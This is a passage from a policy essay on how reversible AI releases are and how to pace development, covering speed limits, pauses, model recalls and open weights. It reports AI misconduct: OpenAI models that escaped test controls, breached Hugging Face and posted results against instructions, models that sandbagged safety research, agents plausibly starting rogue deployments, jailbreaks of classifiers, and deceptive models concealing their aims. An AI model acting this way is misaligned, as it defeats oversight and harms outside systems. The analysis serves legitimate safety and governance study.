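The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a company expands its system every month, and each month without a disaster makes it slightly more confident. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, that confidence may be enough to justify another expansion for the company but not for society. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a company can become just optimistic enough to keep paying. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let regulators raise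 or lower the limit, but only as the regulators themselves learn more.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a technology that people learn about both as a company scales it up and as time passes, for example when a side effect takes years to appear. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper finds that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company may expand in each period and changes as the regulator learns. Of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

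This resembles staged release, except that the regulator sets the size of each stage. It has a stronger justification than the other models because it doesn't require anyone to choose between the two kinds of learning. But the result doesn't determine how high the limit should be, so the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger and a way to measure how far a company has scaled up. The result also relies on worst-case reasoning, which people who expect large benefits from AI may find too cautious.

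### Newer work on pauses and pilots

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) considers when to schedule a pause in AI development for safety research. Research done during an early pause protects people through more of the development that follows, but some of it may be out of date by the time stronger models arrive. A late pause leaves the earlier models less safe, and the pause itself may be dangerous if powerful models are already running. The paper finds that postponing the pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have gone out of date; otherwise, an earlier pause is better. How quickly such knowledge goes out of date for more capable models is an open question.

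*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) looks at a company deciding whether to adopt AI in its own business. The company can deploy now and earn money immediately, wait for better models, or pay for a limited pilot. Waiting keeps its options open but doesn't show it how AI would work in its own offices, which a pilot does at limited cost. The paper counts only the company's own gains and losses, so it doesn't show whether a pilot is good for society.

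Earlier research warns that not every decision made in steps is a real option. It is one only if the decision maker has a credible right to choose later, a limited possible loss and a real decision still to make. A developer that calls its release a first stage but has already promised investors the full product may have no real decision left.

All of these models also leave out rival developers. If a competitor is about to release a similar system, waiting prevents less harm. But a developer that waits can learn from the competitor's users, so its learning is independent even though the competitor's is dependent. Each might then prefer the other to go first, although commercial pressure usually pushes each to release first.

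### When environmental scholars would use adaptive management

Environmental scholars have reached similar conclusions with less mathematics. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011), Holly Doremus argues for using adaptive management only where an agency lacks information that matters to its decision, has good prospects of getting it in time, and can still change course afterward. An irreversible project fails the third condition, and a project whose effects appear after fifty years may fail the second, even if the agency could in principle reverse it.

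In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (2006), Robin Gregory, Dan Ohlson and Joseph Arvai give a longer set of criteria. They ask how long an experiment would take and how large an area it would cover, what kinds of uncertainty it could reduce, what it would cost and put at risk, and whether the institutions and people involved would support it. People may refuse on principle to experiment with some things, such as the last population of a species, even if scientists could learn a lot from it.

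The Interior Department's technical guide poses yes-or-no questions for making the decision, including whether managers can state their objectives explicitly, whether monitoring can inform their decisions, and whether they can adjust what they do in response. If any answer is no, the guide suggests that another approach may be better.

By these criteria, adaptive management suits a hosted chatbot that tends to flatter people. Its developer can measure flattery within days and replace the model within hours. The effect of AI on entry-level hiring is a harder case because it may take years to separate from the ordinary business cycle, and by then firms will have reorganized. Gans would reply that a laboratory can't measure the effect either. A problem like this fails the criteria, but that doesn't mean up-front assessment would handle it any better.

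The dissenting view that no category of problem should be off limits to adaptive management is worth taking seriously, because an agency that rejects the method may still have to act under uncertainty. If it builds a dam, it should monitor the fish and adjust the flow of water, even though it can't restore the flooded valley.

Monitoring a project that is going ahead anyway is nearly always worthwhile if someone can use the results, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems. It is much harder to justify approving a project on the grounds that monitoring will catch any problems, and the criteria matter most for that decision.

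### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the broadest case for learning by acting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids trying anything new until it is shown to be harmless. The rule prevents the harm that new things cause, but it also prevents the knowledge and benefits that would have made people safer.

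He emphasized the dangers that people already live with. A new vaccine may injure a few patients, but a regulator who delays it leaves many more exposed to the disease. Deaths from the disease are just as irreversible, but they attract less attention because nobody can identify the people the vaccine would have saved. Delaying an AI system that helps doctors detect cancer earlier could cause the same kind of harm. In the two-period example, never releasing the system is worth 0 only because the calculation leaves out anything that gets worse while people wait.

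Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. He accepted that anticipation works when people understand a danger well. But he thought they usually know too little, and that money spent guarding against imagined dangers leaves less for real ones. A wealthy society with good hospitals and flexible institutions can cope with many kinds of surprises. This argument is close to Gans's point about preparing for harm, and it is a reasonable case for spending on cybersecurity whatever developers decide about their next model.

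The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *No Moral Nukes* (1980) that trial and error is appropriate only when the errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them in time. A reactor accident might do enormous harm, far more than the lesson would be worth, and the effects of leaking waste might not appear until it was too late to change the policy.

Supporters of precaution can also appeal to option value. Sunstein describes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which society accepts a loss, called a premium, to preserve the status quo and keep its options open while it gathers information. The term is useful because it implies that caution requires a sacrifice, which can be too large. Giving up 9 to avoid an expected loss of 4 would be a bad bargain, and giving up anything is pointless if the information will never come.

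Wildavsky could accept much of this, since he wanted many small trials so that no single mistake would be ruinous. But someone has to judge beforehand whether a trial is small. The number of users is a poor measure of a trial's size when a few users could cause all of the harm, as the last row of the 5 percent table shows. So even a developer that prefers trial and error has to do some assessment before release, at least enough to estimate how bad the worst error could be.

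## Which AI releases can be undone?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Unreleased models also cause some harm, so a policy that starts at release may start too late.

Even a complete withdrawal may leave much of the harm in place. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters that trick people out of their savings, switching it off stops it from writing more letters but does not recover the money already lost. Since irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting, a developer needs to know before a release which effects would outlast a withdrawal.

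### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control order. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

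The government's concern must be inferred from partial accounts. Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a broader fear in the administration that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the most advanced models. That fear would explain the use of export controls. Officials also had some reason to act on incomplete information, because a method that exposes minor flaws might expose serious ones within days.

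Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws in the demonstration as minor and previously known, and says other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

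Two weeks of further testing supported Anthropic's view of the finding. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the original report and could repeat the comparison.

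The dispute arose partly because Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who bypasses them may still be far from getting anything dangerous, and Anthropic thinks this was true of the Amazon researchers. But an official who hears only that somebody bypassed the classifiers can't tell how close that person came to getting something dangerous.

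Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order, on July 1. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

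### What the recall proved

The suspension is good evidence that a company can recall a hosted model quickly, even when it does not want to, but weaker evidence that a recall would come in time to prevent serious harm. The warning came from researchers at a company that works with Anthropic, and Anthropic knew of no harmful result. Criminals who discovered a serious bypass would keep it secret for as long as they could.

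The recall also did not undo what had happened in the first three days. If an attacker had used Fable on its first morning to find twenty flaws in hospital software, the attacker would still have had the list after the recall. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable, so it might have found the conversation and warned the software's makers. Good records can make some harm repairable, provided someone reads them before the attacker acts.

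Because Anthropic could not suspend only the users the order covered, security teams that were using Mythos 5 to fix flaws lost it for at least two weeks. Officials and executives will hesitate to recall a model if they must cut off everyone, so a developer that can close one tier of access or block one kind of task is likely to act sooner.

Agreeing on what counts as a serious jailbreak would also help. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale that would score jailbreaks on four measures: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A jailbreak that let beginners break into power stations would presumably score high on all four.

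After the suspension, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. A hospital in Lyon that relied on a US model, for example, would have had no say in its withdrawal. The ability to recall a system makes it safer in one way, but also makes it less dependable for its users.

### When users object

Fable 5 had been out for three days, and its users could go back to Anthropic's other models. A model that people have used for a year is much harder to withdraw. OpenAI learned this with GPT-4o, although it had replaced a flattering update to that model within about five days in April 2025.

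In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and subscribers got the old model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

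On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). For a service with a few hundred million daily users, that would be a few hundred thousand people. Some of them organized as the #keep4o movement, which accused OpenAI in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the notice it had promised.

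Researchers found two kinds of dependence in the protesters' posts. In a sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 27 percent expressed some attachment to the model as a companion. Other users had built their work around the model, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English, includes the example of a user who had cried all morning.

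*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the protest movement by theme. Roughly a tenth concerned users' rights and the governance of AI, including how much power a provider should have to change a model, and another tenth concerned collective action. The posts show what a developer will face when it withdraws a popular model, but not how most users felt, because they come from people who cared enough to protest.

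These protests matter for safety because the people most attached to a model may include those it is harming. The Raine family's lawsuit concerns GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If OpenAI had discovered a serious new danger in GPT-4o in August 2025, it would have had to explain the danger to people already campaigning to keep the model. An abrupt withdrawal could also distress someone who relies on the model for support.

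OpenAI's eventual withdrawal of GPT-4o was only partial. The model remained available to software developers after it left ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026), and some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). A developer could make later withdrawals easier by announcing a retirement date at launch, helping users move their work, and telling them from the start that it may withdraw a model without notice in an emergency. These steps wouldn't remove users' attachment to a model, but they would give people less reason to feel deceived.

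### Results that others have already copied

Developers can withdraw access to a model more easily than they can take back knowledge it has made public. OpenAI's long-running model, against instructions, posted online a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Other participants in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible saw the post before OpenAI closed it. OpenAI lists six successive record-breaking entries that credit the post and together brought the record down from 3,030 steps to 2,890.

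One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The model found the post, used the idea and credited it. So a result that OpenAI had meant to keep on an internal messaging service passed from its AI system to Anthropic's before anyone could stop it.

A rival can also copy a hosted model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to detect attempts to copy Fable. Citing federal investigations, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to copy American models this way. If the original developer withdraws its model, the imitation stays in use, possibly without the original's safeguards.

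### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model is a set of files. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can remove the official copy, publish a safer version or change the license for future users, but none of these steps changes the copies people already have. The classifiers that protect a hosted model are separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. That person can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to one recent Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

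The developer therefore has to judge the model by what other people could turn it into. OpenAI tried to do this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers imitated a well-equipped attacker. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it to solve hacking puzzles.

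Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took the results into account when it decided to release the models.

This is a much better test for an irreversible release than checking whether the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests. But it measured only what OpenAI could achieve with 2025 training methods, and people can apply newer methods to the same files in 2027. The comparison with other open models also has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 in 2019, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

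In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. This approach resembles adaptive management, and it was sensible for the models of 2024. However, officials would have no way to recall a model once its weights were released, so what they learned from watching it could only help them restrict later models.

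Open models have since become far more capable. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Withholding it gave defenders five valuable months to find and patch flaws, but could not keep the ability out of public hands for longer than that.

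The committees' chairmen warned in November that Chinese models were spreading through American businesses as Huawei and ZTE equipment once spread through telephone networks. Removing that equipment took years, and Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the warning as one of several years and billions of dollars spent on replacing the models, but that estimate is based on the comparison with Huawei. The chairmen write only that replacing the models can take months.

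Even these estimates assume that companies want to cooperate. The report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help a bank find and replace a model it no longer trusted. But the list would do nothing about a criminal's copy, which a recall can't reach. In September and October, for example, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

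The chairmen are concerned about China, but an American open-weight model would be just as hard to recall, and the report recommends building more of them. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because permanence also protects honest users. No government can switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own machines, and the Europeans who complained about a kill switch would have kept access to an open-weight model throughout June. But a developer can't give honest users this protection without also giving it to people who misuse the model.

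### Harm before release

A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that testing before release works best for products whose main danger is to the customer, such as cars and toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives three ways an unreleased model could cause harm: someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended.

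A test just before release comes too late for any of these. METR adds that training a model is in one respect less reversible than releasing it. A developer can close a hosted service to end public misuse, but the model can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps it. METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, protect the weights more carefully, and tell the public how they manage these risks.

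Limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model was a good way to discover its failures because staff are few, known to the company and easy to watch. But a model can affect outsiders even when every user is an employee. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of the year. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge.

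A less deliberate escape followed in July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models got around the controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to find answers to the test. They also obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company had never intended to release.

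Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI also was not running its usual monitors of models' reasoning on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had noticed related behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

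The incident complicates the choice between assessment and deployment, because the harm came from an assessment in which OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they needed. Testing a dangerous ability is itself a small release unless the tester can contain the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports similar cases from the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

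### OpenAI's two pauses

After the breach, OpenAI slowed work on models it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18.

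Besides the breach, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Given only a general goal, a model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and required monitoring of many more training runs and tests. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored work.

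The new controls failed about a month later. On September 20 a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's safety argument had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

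Both pauses are evidence that a developer can stop work before release and repair its controls, though this takes time and money. The pauses could not undo the breach at Hugging Face, and someone could still steal a paused model.

Many proposed and existing rules would not have covered these events. The White House's voluntary framework concerns models that a company is about to share with partners, so it would not cover a research model that nobody plans to release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report incidents only when they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach happened during a structured test. The draft is dated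 three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the bill's sponsors may not have considered such a case.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test models for scheming before staff use them. Rules that start this early would slow some harmless research. A reasonable compromise would be to apply them once a model could do serious damage if it escaped or someone stole it, whether or not its developer plans to release it.

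Staging a release limits harm only when the harm grows with exposure, so the kinds of release differ in that respect as well as in what a developer can take back:

| Kind of release | What the developer can withdraw | What persists | Does harm grow with exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use and testing | Access, and the model itself if nobody has copied it | Damage to outside systems; stolen copies | Only loosely, since one test can harm outsiders |
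| Hosted model for vetted users | Access, within a day | Work already done, including any flaws found | Usually, though one dishonest user could do most of the damage |
| Hosted model for the public | Access, within a day, but against more resistance as people come to depend on it | Harm already done; dependence; abilities that rivals have copied | Yes for bad advice or flattery; much less for a single catastrophic misuse |
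| Published result or method | The original post | Copies, and what readers have learned | Little, once the first capable readers have it |
| Open-weight model | The official download | Every copy, with or without its safeguards | Often, but the developer can't limit the exposure |

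## Do lessons from today's models hold for more capable ones?

Iterative deployment works only if AI systems show each kind of failure while they are still too weak for it to be fatal, and if the fixes developers find keep working on stronger systems. In 2025 and 2026, models showed several worrying failures while the damage was small. There is much less evidence that fixes keep working on stronger models, and faster progress is probably leaving developers less time to use what they learn.

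### How trial and error could fail

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. With most dangers, a society can "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". Bostrom argued that this approach can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be able to use the lesson.

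His argument rules out learning from the final, fatal error, but developers could still learn about it from smaller errors if those resemble it closely enough.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) gives several reasons why lessons from today's models may not hold for more capable ones. He accepts that in most fields engineers succeed by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He expects people to survive if that works for AI, so he thinks safety researchers should focus on the cases where it fails.

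Two of these cases were already familiar. If AI's abilities jump suddenly, the system that makes the jump has to be safe on the first attempt. If a system behaves well to deceive the people watching it, they see nothing to fix. Wentworth spends most of the essay on less dramatic failures that can happen without either.

People can hide problems while trying to remove them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect because it corrects some faults but also favors faults that raters overlook. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits this description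 fairly well, although people noticed within days.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage, and the design works. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could also be used to make a bomb until the plans have spread widely. Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades, on a large population, to show what the lead was doing to people. Asking an AI system what to worry about helps only if people can check the answer. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not easily tell a true warning about it from a false one.

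The last failure is that trial and error improves only what people can measure. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a campaigner can experiment to find the message that gets Bob to vote for Alice, but such experiments wouldn't help Bob work out whether he should vote for her.

The essay convincingly describes these ways learning can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they occur. Partial feedback is also possible. Researchers can often turn a problem that looks untestable into a smaller one they can test, for example by training a model to hide something and then seeing whether their methods find it.

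### One decisive test

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish the time before an AI system could defeat humanity from the time after. Before that point, a system that turns against people loses, and researchers can study what went wrong. But a safety method has to work on the first system that could win, and researchers will have developed it entirely on systems that couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch.

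They also expect few intermediate systems to learn from. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped write as an introduction to the argument, uses the board game Go as an example. Within about a year, computers went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will master work that is harder to score.

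Earlier tests may help even if the decisive test comes only once. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had rehearsed everything except roughly the last 15 kilometers of the descent. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI, unlike the Moon, might behave differently during a rehearsal.

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes a way to address this difficulty. Developers would first get AI systems to follow instructions in situations where disobedience could do little harm. They would then check that the systems aren't faking obedience, and study how behavior carries over between situations until they can predict it. Only then would they rely on the systems where disobedience could be catastrophic. That last step still has to work the first time, but developers would be relying on a prediction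 from a tested theory.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and work carefully toward one that accepts it in all situations. The essay is sympathetic to this idea but still calls an attempt to build a correctable superintelligence reckless and likely to fail.

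In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that is impossible, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together just short of superintelligence. They would use their lead over other developers, perhaps two or six months, to study the most advanced models they have. Lessons from those models should require less extrapolation to superintelligence than lessons from a 2024 chatbot. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, and it gives researchers very little time.

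### Why good behavior may be weak evidence

A long record of good behavior is evidence against a danger only if the danger would probably have caused bad behavior during that time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a new model has the intended aims, a 9 percent chance that it has other aims and shows them in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a 1 percent chance that it has other aims and conceals them until it could achieve them.

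The model then completes 10,000 tasks without a fault. A model that slipped once in 1,000 tasks would have only a 0.0045 percent chance of doing that, so the developer can practically rule it out. But a concealing model would have produced the same clean record, and the probability that the model is concealing bad aims rises slightly, from 1 percent to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1 percent. The total chance of bad aims has fallen from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, but another million clean tasks would not lower it further.

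Training can make this worse. If developers train a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, some of the training may teach it better aims and some may teach it to avoid getting caught, and both would reduce the misbehavior they see.

This is a reason to collect other kinds of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, its internal workings, and experiments in which researchers give it a believable chance to misbehave. Models have not been especially good at concealment so far. GPT-5.2, for example, often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. But a model's awareness that it is being tested also makes the experiments less reliable, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it when a later model quietly did worse work on safety research.

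### Gradual progress and slow adoption

OpenAI answers that AI progress is continuous. It says the steady growth in AI's usefulness helps safety because people can adjust to each improvement. It also acknowledges that some future model may pose unacceptable risks. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed but not the model itself.

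In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agrees that iterative deployment was helping at the time, but thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on progress being continuous. A capability can grow smoothly and still reach a level at which an old precaution stops working. He expects safeguards to fail at about the point where failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. Removing the last step that needs a human, for instance, might be a small technical change with very large effects. Mowshowitz concludes that iterative deployment works well only when developers also use it to learn when to stop.

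Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, make a different case for having time to learn, one that depends less on what happens in laboratories. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and changing organizations to use them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

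They use the same reasoning against the one-chance argument. They argue that no hospital or power company would give an AI system control of something vital before it had proved reliable at less important work, so the system would face many tests first. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Better AI also helps the people looking for deception, and they can examine a model's internals.

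Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had produced. They want society to invest in resilience, which would help even if developers learned too late.

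Slow adoption protects people well against harms that reach them through institutions, but it does much less about what happens inside an AI company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to use the models.

Slow adoption also delays the lessons, so a fast-moving developer learns little from society about its newest model. If schools take three years to adopt an AI tutor and another two to see its effect on writing, the developer gets useful results about a model it replaced long ago. The delay does limit the harm, because fewer children will have used the tutor in the meantime.

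### What has carried over so far

The events of 2026 support the claim that failures appear early. OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions while only a few staff were using it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe a similar progression in the summer's incidents, in which agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, were more active online in June, and hacked other companies in July. The essay rightly presents this as evidence of danger, but it is also roughly what supporters of iterative deployment would hope for, since the warnings came while the damage was still limited.

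It is less clear how well anyone used the warnings. An early warning in May did not prevent the July breach, and about a month after OpenAI tightened its controls in August, another model found a gap in them. Each repair may have closed the route researchers saw without changing the model's tendency to look for one. This resembles Wentworth's worry that training can hide a problem without fixing it, although here the problem stayed visible.

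Ordinary misbehavior has also carried over unevenly from one model to the next. OpenAI had known about calculator hacking since GPT-5.1, yet it became more common in GPT-5.4, while some other kinds of misbehavior became rarer. OpenAI's figures don't separate the kinds it tried to fix from those it left alone, so they are only indirect evidence about fixes. Still, they give reason to doubt that a problem solved in one model will stay solved in the next.

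Safeguards outside the model probably last longer. When developers replace a model, they can keep the classifier that screens requests for dangerous chemistry and reuse the tests they built after earlier failures. But each mistake can do more harm when the model is more capable. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 may be good enough for a model that can only summarize textbooks but far from adequate for one that can design experiments.

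### Is there still time to learn?

A lesson helps with the next system only if people notice the problem, find its cause and repair it before the next large advance. Suppose those steps take three, two and three months. Suppose also that a large advance, meaning as much progress as developers used to make in a year, now takes half as long:

| | Noticed | Diagnosed | Repaired | Next large advance |
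|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
| Twice the pace | Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 8 | Month 6 |
| Twice the pace, with AI halving the time for diagnosis and repair | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5.5 | Month 6 |

In the second row, the more capable model arrives two months before the repair. In the third, AI speeds up safety work enough that the repair is finished just in time. But AI can't do much to shorten the first three months if the problem appears only after people have used the system for a while.

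METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of model improvement at the company had about doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

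The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, the eight-month repair in the example would be ready before the next large advance, which would come after 8.6 months. At 1.9 times, the advance would come after 6.3 months, before the repair was ready. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect progress to look fastest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

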